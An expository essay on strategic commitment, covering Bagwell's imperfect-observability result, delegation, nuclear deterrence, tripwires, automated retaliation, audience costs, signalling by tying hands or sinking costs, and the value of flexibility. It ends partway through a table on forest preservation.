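Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that the advantage of committing first can disappear if there is even a slight chance that the other side misreads the commitment. His example was a market in which one firm chooses its output before another. The same can happen in the bridge game if burning the bridge slightly harms the side that burns it.

Suppose burning the bridge lowers the defender's payoff by 0.1, and the attacker has a scout who reports correctly 99 times in 100, whether or not the bridge stands.

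Suppose also that the attacker is certain the defender will burn the bridge, and so plans to stay away. If the scout reports that the bridge still stands, the attacker assumes the scout has made one of his rare mistakes and still stays away. A defender who expects this will keep the bridge, because he then gets 2 instead of 1.9. The attacker was therefore wrong to be certain that the defender would burn it.

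The opposite expectation, that the bridge stands, is stable. An attacker who is certain of it will dismiss any report of a fire as a mistake and attack. The defender then does better to keep the bridge, retreat and get 1 than to burn it, have to fight and get −0.1. This is the only equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random, and the defender does no better in it than if the attacker had no scout.

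Bagwell proved the general version for games in which the second player always has a single best reply. If neither player randomises, a game with an imperfect signal has the same equilibria as one in which both players move at the same time. This is true however small the error is, even if a scout is wrong only once in a million reports.

The result requires that the defender lose something by burning the bridge. Otherwise he would have no reason to abandon his plan to burn it. The result also requires that either report from the scout be possible whether or not the bridge stands. If the scout walked across the bridge, he would have proof that it was there, so the attacker could not dismiss his report as a mistake.

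### How randomising restores the advantage

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. When players can use mixed strategies, his game also has an equilibrium close to full commitment if errors are rare.

In this equilibrium of the bridge game, the defender burns the bridge 99 times in 100. The defender keeps the bridge as rarely as the scout makes a mistake, so a report that the bridge stands is equally likely to be right or wrong. Attacking after such a report gives the attacker 2 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 1. Staying put also gives it 1, so it is willing to attack some of the time.

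If the attacker attacks after about 10 per cent of reports that the bridge stands, keeping the bridge saves the defender 0.1 but raises the chance of an attack from about 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent. These effects cancel out, so the defender is willing to randomise too. In general, if the scout errs with probability ε and burning costs c, the defender burns the bridge with probability 1−ε, and the attacker attacks with probability c/(1−3ε) after a report that it stands.

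With a 1 per cent error rate, the game has three equilibria:

| Chance that the defender burns the bridge | Defender's expected result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 per cent | 1.006 |
| 99 per cent | 1.898 |

If the attacker could see the bridge perfectly, the defender would get 1.9, so he loses almost nothing in the last equilibrium. Even if the scout is wrong one time in ten, the corresponding equilibrium gives the defender 1.87. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria for Bagwell's own payoffs and found the same pattern. The equilibrium with a high chance of commitment existed as long as the signal was at least 75 per cent accurate.

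It is less clear why players would arrive at this equilibrium rather than the one without commitment. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that rational players would choose it under one theory of equilibrium selection. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied populations of players who gradually switch to strategies that do better. Under most of the learning processes they examined, the players could end up without commitment, and in typical cases they always did. Only one process always led to commitment, and it required players to know more about each other's current behaviour than Oechssler and Schlag thought realistic.

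Randomising does not always help, even in theory. In *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, Bhaskar (2009) studied leaders who must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price, and found that no mixed equilibrium in that setting comes close to the outcome with perfect observation.

### When the rival has a reason to look

Bagwell's argument requires the attacker to be completely sure, before the scout returns, of what the defender will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that in practice a rival usually has some doubt about the other side's preferences, beliefs or rationality, and so has a reason to act on what it sees.

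A little doubt of this kind is enough to make burning the bridge worthwhile again. Suppose one defender in twenty has no explosives, the attacker cannot tell which defenders these are, and all the others burn their bridges. A report that the bridge stands is now correct about 84 per cent of the time, so the attacker attacks when he receives one. A defender with explosives expects a payoff of 1.88 if he burns the bridge and 1.01 if he keeps it. Neither side has to randomise. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer use the same reasoning to explain a 1999 result by the economist Giovanni Maggi, who found that private information about the first player can restore the value of commitment.

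Bagwell's problem also arises when the rival sees perfectly but has to pay to look. An attacker certain that the bridge is gone will not pay for a scout, so the defender can save the cost of burning it. Here too, randomising can help. If a scout costs the attacker 0.05, then in one equilibrium the defender burns the bridge 95 per cent of the time, and the attacker sends a scout 10 per cent of the time and otherwise stays away. The defender's expected payoff is 1.9, the same as if the attacker always looked.

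This solution works when players choose among a few distinct actions. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that games with a continuous range of actions may have no mixed equilibrium that restores the value of commitment. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that a small cost of observation destroys this value in many standard games, such as those in which firms choose how much to produce, but that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, recovered the full value by letting the second player choose how much to spend on a more precise signal.

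Commitment is weakened less when the other side only sometimes gets clear news than when it always gets a slightly doubtful report. Suppose the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of learning for certain whether the bridge stands, and otherwise learns nothing. An attacker that expects the defender to burn the bridge stays away when it learns nothing. The defender does burn it, because keeping it would gain him 0.1 but carry a 20 per cent chance of an attack that would lower his payoff by 1. There is also an equilibrium in which he never burns the bridge, but it disappears once the chance of clear news exceeds 55 per cent.

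In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) tested this kind of all-or-nothing observation in experimental markets. First movers gained more when second movers were more likely to see the first move, but did not fully exploit the advantage.

A rival who sees a player's commitment may still not know which of the remaining options the player will use. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, show that this can leave the player worse off than having no power to commit. In one example, a firm must publicly choose between producing 1/8 to 1/3 of a unit and producing an amount outside that range. Without any commitment, it would produce 5/11. If it chooses to stay outside the range, its rival may expect it to produce only 1/8 and therefore produce a large amount. The firm's best remaining choice is then 1/8. To avoid this, the firm may settle for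 producing 1/3, which earns it about a third less than it would have made without committing.

### Huck and Müller's experiment

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The first player chose between two moves, S and C, and the second player then did the same after receiving a signal about the first player's choice. The payoffs were in German marks:

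| First player's move | Second player's move | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | 4.80 | 2.40 |
| S | C | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| C | S | 6.40 | 3.20 |
| C | C | 3.20 | 4.80 |

The second player does best by copying the first, so a first player who visibly commits to S gets 4.80. But if the second player will choose S anyway, the first would rather choose C and get 6.40, just as a player would rather avoid the loss from burning the bridge. When the signal of the first player's choice is imperfect, the only equilibrium without randomising is for both to choose C.

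In one group, each second player saw the first player's move directly. In the other two, they saw a signal that was wrong 1 per cent of the time in one group and 10 per cent in the other. To produce the signal, each first player put a note of the move in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the correct move or the wrong one on the outside. Everyone played five rounds, each with a different partner. Huck and Müller later ran a ten-round session with another 22 students and a 10 per cent error rate.

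| Signal | First players choosing S in the first round | First players choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong 1 per cent of the time | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Wrong 10 per cent of the time, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong 10 per cent of the time, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In Bagwell's equilibrium, everyone chooses C in the last three rows. Inexperienced players came close to this only when errors were common, and they moved away from it as they learned. Second players mostly trusted the signal, choosing C in only 16 of the 212 cases where it indicated S. First players discovered this and committed more often. The group with a perfect signal did not improve, which Huck and Müller attribute mainly to boredom with such a simple game.

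The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), again reported no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players. Müller, who co-wrote it, attributed the findings in a follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters*, to the quality of the signal and not to players' knowledge of who had moved first. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also describe an experiment by Morgan and Várdy in which commitment kept its value when looking was cheap but not when it was expensive.

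These experiments suggest that small, accidental errors in the signal do little damage to a commitment, but they do not show what happens when the first player can fake the signal. The students knew that a random draw decided whether the signal was right. A real defender might light a fire beside the bridge to make it look as if it was burning, and an attacker that suspects this has good reason to distrust what it sees.

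### Secret contracts and renegotiation

Delegation is especially easy to fake, because a contract can still look binding to outsiders after the people who signed it have changed it. Suppose the defender keeps his bridge but gives command to an officer who will lose his pension if he retreats. An attacker that sees the contract and trusts it will stay away. But the defender and the officer can secretly sign a second contract that restores the pension. Even if they haven't done this before an attack, they both have a reason to do it afterwards, since the defender would rather retreat than fight. An attacker that expects this will ignore the original contract.

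In a 1991 paper, the economist Michael Katz analysed contracts that the other side cannot see. He found that hiring agents leads to the same set of equilibrium outcomes as playing the game in person, provided the contract can settle any conflict between an agent and the person who hired him. An attacker cannot respond to terms it does not know about, so the defender chooses the terms that suit him best given what he expects the attacker to do, just as he would choose his own actions.

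A hidden contract can still support an attacker's existing belief. If the attacker already thinks the officer has binding orders to fight, it stays away, and the defender loses nothing by keeping those orders in place. But giving the orders did not create that belief, and the defender cannot use them to correct an attacker that believes the opposite. Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai studied unobserved delegation in the ultimatum game in 1997 and reached a more qualified conclusion than Katz. In their analysis, whether a delegate helps depends on the kind of contract he has and on whether the other side has some chance of learning its terms.

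A delegate is more useful when changing his instructions is slow, as with the board in Schelling's house sale, or must happen in public, as when a legislature amends a law. An officer is also hard to release from his orders when his superiors cannot contact him.

### Cutting communication

Schelling noticed that a player can sometimes win by ending a conversation. In one of his examples, a couple argue by telephone about where to meet for dinner. The wife says which restaurant she is going to and hangs up. Her husband can no longer persuade her to go elsewhere, so he has to join her or eat alone.

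Cutting communication can also protect someone from threats, since there is no point in threatening a person who cannot receive the threat. A kidnapper who cannot get a ransom note to the family has no way to make them pay. But the person making the threat must know that his target is unreachable before he commits himself. Otherwise he may bind himself to do something terrible unless he receives an answer, and then have to carry it out against someone who never knew about the demand.

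The attacker in the bridge game can use the same tactic. If the defender knows that the attacker will see the bridge, he burns it, and the attacker gets 1 by staying away. If the attacker visibly dismisses all its scouts, burning the bridge can no longer deter it, so the defender keeps the bridge and retreats, and the attacker gets 2. An attacker that ignores its scouts in secret gains nothing, because the defender will still burn the bridge. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make the same point about markets, where the second firm suffers because its rival knows that it is watching, not because of the information itself.

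Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows what can go wrong when a commitment is irreversible but secret. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday device that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, and nobody can switch it off. A rogue American general sends his bombers to attack a few days before the Soviet leader plans to announce the device. It cannot deter the general because he does not know it exists. The American government learns of the device while the bombers are still in the air and tries to call them back, but one has a damaged radio and never receives the order.

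## Deterrence by giving up the option to back down

Nuclear deterrence has the same structure as the bridge game, except that fighting is far worse for both sides. During the Cold War, the Soviet army was much stronger than the forces of NATO, the American-led alliance, in Europe, so the United States threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, so once an invasion had begun, an American president would have had to choose between losing Western Europe and starting a war that might destroy American cities. Many Europeans and Americans doubted that a president would choose the war, and the Soviet government could doubt it too.

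Making a threat bigger does not make it more credible, because the more terrible the response, the less anyone would want to carry it out. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on threats and promises, asks whether the United States could credibly threaten to destroy Moscow, a city of ten million, over the invasion of a country of one million. An opponent can exploit this reluctance with salami tactics, taking what it wants in steps too small to justify a war. In Slantchev's example, no step is a clear invasion that calls for a response. Soviet advisers arrive in East Germany, tanks follow to help with training, border incidents bring in another division, and finally the Soviets close the route to West Berlin.

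Slantchev argues that a threat can be credible even if it would hurt the side making it more than the target, contrary to the common view. The threatener has to prefer carrying out the threat to giving way, and the target has to prefer giving way to suffering it, but neither condition requires the target to suffer more.

### Troops as a tripwire

Schelling's best-known remedy was to put some of one's own soldiers in the attacker's path. In 1966 he described the Western garrison in Berlin, which had 12,000 troops, 7,000 of them American. They could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but they could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". After such losses, an American government would find it much harder to do nothing. Slantchev adds that a garrison helps against salami tactics, because an attacker needs a large force to overcome it, and using one leaves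 no doubt about the attacker's intentions.

*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) argues that forces too small to stop or seriously slow an attack do little to deter one. One reason is that the deaths of these troops may not have the political effect that Schelling expected. The United States lost peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993, and both times it eventually withdrew without a public backlash. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent.

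An attacker may also hope to win before help arrives. Once it has taken the territory and dug in, driving it out is harder than defending the territory would have been, and the defender may decide to accept the loss. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours.

Reiter and Poast also question the Berlin example. Soviet and East German records show that leaders discussed migration, diplomatic recognition and access to the city, but not an invasion of West Berlin, even as a contingency. If nobody planned an attack, the garrison cannot be credited with stopping one. This removes the best evidence for tripwires, but it does not prove that the garrison was useless, since leaders may not bother to plan an attack that they consider out of the question.

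Their main test is Korea. In March 1949, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000 and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined. By September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950, Stalin approved the invasion after Kim assured him it would be over in days. Stalin told Kim that the Americans should not have time to come to their senses.

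This is good evidence that Stalin cared about American troops and wanted a quick victory, but weaker evidence that the troops' withdrawal caused the war, as Reiter and Poast acknowledge. Some historians believe that a January 1950 speech by the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, encouraged Stalin by appearing to leave South Korea outside the area that the United States would defend. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen. But other things had changed too. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, and the Communists had won the civil war in China.

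In their third case, a counterfactual, they argue that a large British force in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany, whose plan depended on crossing Belgium quickly. In 1912, Alfred von Schlieffen, the plan's original author, wrote that the march would be very difficult if the English army was there. A token force would not have posed that difficulty.

Surveys suggest that attacks on troops have a small effect on public opinion. Ward, in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), reports that Americans were about 3 percentage points more likely to support intervention if the invaded country hosted tens of thousands of American troops than if it hosted none. A few thousand troops had the same effect, and an alliance treaty added about 5 points. Expected casualties and the chances of victory mattered more. That survey measured the effect of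 the troops' presence but not of their deaths. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021), a preprint of work published in 2023, reports two experiments in which hypothetical attacks on troops raised support for escalation only modestly. The pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation.

Slack, in a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that the literature underestimates the political power of tripwires and overlooks their use without nuclear weapons. Opinion surveys cannot settle whether tripwires are weak, because governments decide whether to fight, and a government may care more about its reputation with allies than the public does.

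A tripwire does the most damage when it fails to deter an attack but still draws the defender into the war. The attacker expects the defender to accept a quick defeat, but the garrison's deaths make it impossible for the defender's government to stay out. Without the garrison, that government might have conceded the territory. In Korea, Stalin hoped for a victory too quick for the Americans to respond, but the United States intervened within days of the invasion, and the war lasted three years.

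### Automatic and delegated retaliation

A government can go further and make retaliation automatic. If a machine will launch the missiles and nobody can stop it, an attacker can't count on the government backing down. Slantchev recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev used this argument over Berlin, claiming that Soviet rockets would fly automatically in a military confrontation.

The danger is that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a scattered attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. If the system has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 40 years is about 33 per cent. A person in charge could recognize a false alarm and prevent a war, but a fully automatic system would start one every time.

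American planners faced a milder version of this problem with the bombers they kept in the air. If a crisis sent the bombers towards their targets and the order to turn back failed to arrive, the bombers could start a war after the crisis was over. Under the "fail-safe" procedure, crews flew to points outside Soviet territory and went home unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made accidental war less likely, but it also made retaliation less certain, because an enemy who cut communications could stop the attack.

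The Soviet Union built a system that partly automated nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter and often nicknamed the Dead Hand. According to the journalist David Hoffman's 2009 history *The Dead Hand*, it went on duty in 1985 and kept people in the chain of command. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the military leadership had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker would have the authority to launch. They would fire rockets that flew across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

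Like the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Perimeter system was secret, and it became widely known in the West only in 1993. It allowed retaliation even after a strike that killed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, later argued that it also made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that their deaths would not prevent a response.

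A government can also delegate the decision to people who would be more willing to carry out the threat. Slantchev mentions proposals to give West Germany direct control of NATO nuclear weapons, because Germans could more credibly threaten to use them against an army invading their own country. But this gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and the opponent may doubt that the decision has really been delegated. A dictator, for example, may find it hard to believe that anyone can overrule a president.

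Recent experiments suggest that automation can make a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, studied whether automating nuclear systems strengthens threats. The MIT Security Studies Program's *How Dangerous Are Autonomous Nuclear Systems?*, a notice for a talk on the research, describes survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, in which automation made threats more credible, but only in a limited set of circumstances. An article in War on the Rocks adds that respondents were more willing to back down when Moscow made its nuclear threats through an automated system. The respondents read a scenario that told them the system was automated, but a real opponent might doubt that it was.

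### Threats that leave something to chance

A president who would never order a nuclear war might still take a step that makes one more likely. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Slantchev explains it using chess with an extra rule. If one player's queen and the other player's knight have both crossed the middle of the board, both players suffer a disaster worse than losing the game. Whoever crosses first is safe, because the other player would cause the disaster by following.

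Now suppose disaster is no longer certain. While both pieces are across, a referee rolls a die every turn, and disaster strikes only on a six. The second player can now follow, since the risk is only one in six each turn. Both players are then in danger until one withdraws. A player with weaker nerves can still win by blocking his own knight's way back, so that only his opponent can end the danger.

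How much risk each side will accept depends on what it could win and lose. Suppose a challenger demands territory. He gets 10 if he obtains it, 0 if he backs down and −90 if war breaks out. If the defender resists and the challenger presses on, there is war with probability w, and otherwise the defender gives way. The challenger's expected payoff from pressing on is 10(1−w) − 90w, or 10 − 100w, so he backs down if the risk of war is above 10 per cent.

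Suppose the defender also gets 10 for keeping the territory, 0 for losing it and −90 for war. He thinks there is a probability x that the challenger is stubborn and will press on whatever the risk. If he resists, he gets 10 with probability 1−x, and otherwise faces a risk w of losing 90. Resisting is better than giving way when w is below (1−x)/(9x).

| Chance that the challenger is stubborn | Highest risk of war the defender will accept | Risks that would also deter an ordinary challenger |
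|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 100 per cent | Anything above 10 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 44 per cent | 10 to 44 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 17 per cent | 10 to 17 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 7 per cent | None |

If the defender could threaten only certain war, he would resist only when the chance that the challenger was stubborn was below 10 per cent. If he can create a risk of war just above 10 per cent, he will resist when that chance is as high as about 53 per cent. The smaller risk deters an ordinary challenger just as well and exposes the defender to a much lower chance of war if the challenger turns out to be stubborn.

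The benefit is much smaller with Slantchev's payoffs. The defender loses 15 in a war, not much more than the 10 he loses by giving way, and an ordinary challenger will accept a risk of up to 80 per cent. Leaving something to chance lets the defender resist when the probability of a stubborn challenger is up to 83 per cent, instead of 80. The tactic is therefore most useful when war would be far worse than giving way, as with nuclear weapons.

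The risk has to be real, and the defender must be unable to call it off, or the challenger will wait for him to do so. The risk will therefore sometimes lead to war. If the challenger has a 40 per cent chance of being stubborn and the defender creates an 11 per cent risk of war, war breaks out 4.4 per cent of the time. If the defender could only threaten certain war, he would give way and there would be no war.

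The danger also grows as a crisis drags on. In the chess game, three rolls of the die carry a 42 per cent chance of disaster. Two players who would have refused that risk at the start can still end up running it, because before each roll they may weigh only the risk of that roll and hope the other is about to withdraw.

Slantchev's account of July 1914 shows how military plans can create such a danger without anyone choosing it. Russia wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone, but its railway timetables did not allow a partial mobilisation to turn into a full one. Because a partial mobilisation would have left it exposed to Germany, Russia mobilised fully. Germany feared a war on two fronts and planned to defeat France first by attacking Belgium within two days of starting to mobilise. Stopping halfway would have left any of these armies in chaos, and none of the governments could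 keep a mobilised army idle for long. Each country therefore had a reason to strike before its opponent was ready, even if it preferred peace.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Most governments that want to look resolute take less drastic steps than building a doomsday machine, such as making public threats, sending troops on exercises or buying weapons. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the American political scientist James Fearon compared two ways such steps can work. A government ties its hands if it arranges to suffer a penalty should it later back down, for example by staking its reputation with voters on a threat. It sinks costs if it uses up resources now that it cannot recover, whatever it does later.

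This example uses numbers from Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, multiplied by ten. A defender holds territory worth 30 to him if he is resolute and 8 if he is irresolute. He knows which he is, but a challenger considers the two equally likely. War costs the defender 15, and he wins it 60 per cent of the time. Fighting is therefore worth 3 to a resolute defender and −10.2 to an irresolute one, while giving up the territory is worth 0 to either. Two-thirds of challengers would leave a defender alone if they were sure he would fight, and the rest would attack anyway. All of them would attack if they were sure he would give way.

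Suppose the defender can only sink costs. If an irresolute defender were mistaken for a resolute one, he would keep the territory two-thirds of the time, which is worth about 5.3 to him. The resolute defender therefore has to spend about 5.3 to show he is not bluffing. His expected payoff is then 15.7, while the irresolute defender, who spends nothing and backs down, gets 0.

Now suppose the defender can tie his hands with a penalty of 11 for backing down. An irresolute defender who does this will fight if attacked, because fighting gives him −10.2 and backing down gives him −11. He keeps the territory two-thirds of the time and fights a losing war otherwise, for an average of 1.9. He would get 0 by giving way, so he ties his hands. The resolute defender does too, and expects 21, since he never pays the penalty.

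Both kinds of defender do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but war becomes twice as likely. When defenders sink costs, war happens only if a resolute defender meets a challenger who can't be deterred, which has a probability of one in six. When they tie their hands, an irresolute defender also fights such a challenger, so the probability is one in three.

Fearon's model also led him to conclude that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but that this creates a greater risk of war. He also found that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. If a signal were weak enough for bluffers to use, challengers would discount it, and a resolute leader would send a stronger one. Fearon recognised that this result does not match history, since leaders often make vaguely threatening statements and later back down.

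In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), the political scientist Kai Quek added two further kinds of signal. He classified signals by when the sender pays and by whether the cost depends on what it does later:

| | Cost is the same whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk cost, such as an expensive military exercise | Reducible cost, such as shelters that partly repay their cost if war comes |
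| Sender pays later | Instalment cost, such as a base with fixed running costs for years | Tied hands, such as a public threat that voters will remember |

The right-hand column lists the signals that can change what the sender later prefers. A government that has built shelters has less to lose from war, so standing firm becomes more attractive. An exercise or an unavoidable bill can show that a government cares about an issue, but it gives the government no new reason to fight.

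A signal also has to persuade its audience. In a 2016 experiment by Quek, participants with more resolve were more likely to pay sunk costs, but paying them did not make their threats more credible to observers.

### Whether voters punish empty threats

Public opinion can tie a leader's hands only if voters punish leaders who back down, a punishment political scientists call an audience cost. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of it, using experiments within opinion surveys. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second version, and higher still when the crisis had escalated further before the president backed down.

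A threat may not tie a leader's hands even if voters dislike empty threats. In the example above, a penalty of 6 would not make an irresolute defender fight, because war would cost him 10.2. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the political cost of going to war. To compare them, they ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

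In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They concentrated on cases that the theory should explain easily, in which a democracy clearly threatened an authoritarian state. They found no case in which a public that had opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They classified the democratic side in the 1956 Suez crisis, which involved the clearest ultimatum, as having backed down without punishment.

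They suggest several reasons. Leaders usually avoid threats that would bind them and prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's 1977 study of twentieth-century crises found no threat that had created a new commitment. Voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches what the leader said, and if they worry about national honour, they do so with or without a threat. Authoritarian opponents may also fail to understand the pressures on an elected leader.

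The Fashoda crisis of 1898 shows how hard it is to separate these effects. Britain published its uncompromising letters to France during a dispute over the upper Nile, and observers thought this had committed the government to its position. But the public was already furious with France, and hardliners in the cabinet were pressing the prime minister to stand firm. Backing down would have damaged him politically even if he had published nothing.

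Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs rarely appear in the historical record because leaders who expect punishment for abandoning a threat will avoid threats they might have to abandon. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that researchers can observe what happens to them when they do. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the doubts about audience costs but find the historical evidence against them unconvincing.

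Later experiments have complicated Tomz's finding. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2009 that audience costs are much smaller when a president can cite new information as the reason for backing down. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, a 2019 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports that Americans also disapprove of foreign leaders who back down, which concern for their own country's reputation cannot explain. The post also criticises the usual comparison between a leader who backs down and one who stayed out from the start, arguing that it makes researchers more likely to find audience costs.

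Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people in a threatened country expect the other side's leader to lose public support at home for backing down. They asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that a foreign country wanted the United States to leave a military base in a neighbouring state. Some read that the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while others read that he made no threat. The share who thought his own people would approve of him was 28.6 percentage points lower among those who read about the empty threat. The drop was about the same for a dictator as for an elected leader, although audience cost theory predicts that democracies have an advantage.

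This answers part of Snyder and Borghard's objection, since ordinary people can work out that an empty threat is embarrassing. But Khrushchev seems to have paid little attention to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis, and a scenario that spells out the threat and the retreat makes the embarrassment easy to notice. Threats also made respondents over 20 points more likely to expect an attack. The experiment does not show how much of this increase came from audience costs, because people may take a threat as a sign of what a country wants to do.

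The evidence suggests that backing down from a public threat hurts leaders, but often too little to force them into war. If the harm is large, two leaders who have both made public threats may be unable to back down, and may fight over something that neither would have fought over at the start.

### When burning bridges beats burning money

Sawada and colleagues examine deterrence when the penalty for backing down is capped. They call tying hands "burning bridges" and sinking costs "burning money", and show that burning bridges can work in two ways.

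A large enough penalty can create resolve, as in the example above, where a defender who would otherwise have given way chose to make himself fight. A penalty can also reveal resolve that already exists. Suppose that only 40 per cent of challengers, instead of two-thirds, would stay away from a defender who was sure to fight. An irresolute defender would then no longer want to commit himself to fighting, because his expected payoff would be −2.9. He might still want to bluff and then back down, but a penalty of 5.4 is enough to make bluffing unprofitable. Only the resolute defender accepts the penalty, so the challenger learns which type he is facing. Neither type incurs the penalty, and war is no more likely than with burning money.

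If a defender can create a penalty large enough either to make an irresolute defender fight or to stop him from bluffing, burning bridges gives a better expected result than burning money. If he cannot, he may do worse. In the original example, where two-thirds of challengers are deterrable, a maximum penalty of 6 is too small for either purpose. In equilibrium, an irresolute defender bluffs two times in nine. Challengers who see the signal therefore cannot be sure that the defender is resolute, and 57 per cent of them attack, including some who would have stayed away if they had been sure. These attacks lead to war when the defender is resolute.

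| What the defender can do | Defender's expected result | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Send no signal | 4.8 | 40 per cent |
| Burn bridges, with a penalty of at most 6 | 7.3 | 29 per cent |
| Burn money | 7.8 | 17 per cent |
| Burn money by a rule fixed in advance, at a cost of 1 | 10.0 | 17 per cent |
| Burn bridges, with a penalty above 10.2 | 11.5 | 33 per cent |

Every signal in this example makes war less likely than silence does, but burning money reduces the risk more than burning bridges does. A penalty that is too weak causes wars because challengers suspect a bluff, and a strong one causes them because an irresolute defender has to fight. If the challenger already thinks the defender is very probably resolute, a weak penalty can also be worse for the defender than an even weaker one. Both kinds of defender then accept the penalty, so accepting it reveals nothing, and the irresolute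 one incurs it whenever a challenger attacks.

Sawada and colleagues propose the rule in the fourth row as an alternative. Before the defender knows how much he will care about a dispute, he commits to a rule specifying which costly action he will take if he turns out to be resolute and which he will take if he does not. Since he cannot depart from the rule, an irresolute defender cannot imitate a resolute one. The signal therefore no longer has to be costly enough to discourage bluffing, so the smallest visible action is sufficient. The defender remains free to fight or back down if an attack comes.

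The best rule can reverse the usual meaning of a costly signal, so that doing nothing shows the defender will fight. Suppose he is resolute with probability 80 per cent, and the action that lowers his payoff least lowers it by 1. If he takes that action only when he is resolute, his expected payoff is 16. If he takes it only when he is irresolute, his expected payoff is 16.6, because he takes it less often.

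Such a rule would need a law or an automated system to enforce it. Sawada and colleagues point to existing plans that link threat levels to costly and visible steps, such as the American DEFCON system of military alert levels. But these plans respond to events that officials can observe, while the proposed rule depends on how much a government values what is in dispute. A government that does not care enough to fight has a strong reason to claim that it does. Unless someone else can check that claim, the challenger has no more reason to believe the signal than to believe an ordinary promise to fight. Sawada and colleagues leave for later research the case in which a government can override its own rule.

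## What is lost when flexibility is given up

A defender who burns his bridge can't retreat from the current attacker, and he also can't bring supplies over it next winter or leave if he learns that the ground was never worth holding. The bridge game leaves out these further losses because the defender in it already knows what every outcome is worth to him. A player who is still learning what the outcomes are worth has a strong reason to keep his options open, even if he isn't risk-averse.

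Economists first set out this reason in work on land use. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) asks when to develop natural land if the development is irreversible and its future value is uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studies a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

### A forest that nobody can restore

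The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the idea with a forest that a government can keep or clear for farming. In an adapted version of its example, farmland would yield 80 in the first period and 120 in the second. The forest would yield 20 in the first period. In the second, it would yield 300 if its plants contain valuable genetic material and 40 if they do not, and both are equally likely. The government will learn which at the start of the second period.

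| Plan | Total if the plants are valuable | Total if they are not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Keep it for good | 320 | 60 | 190 |
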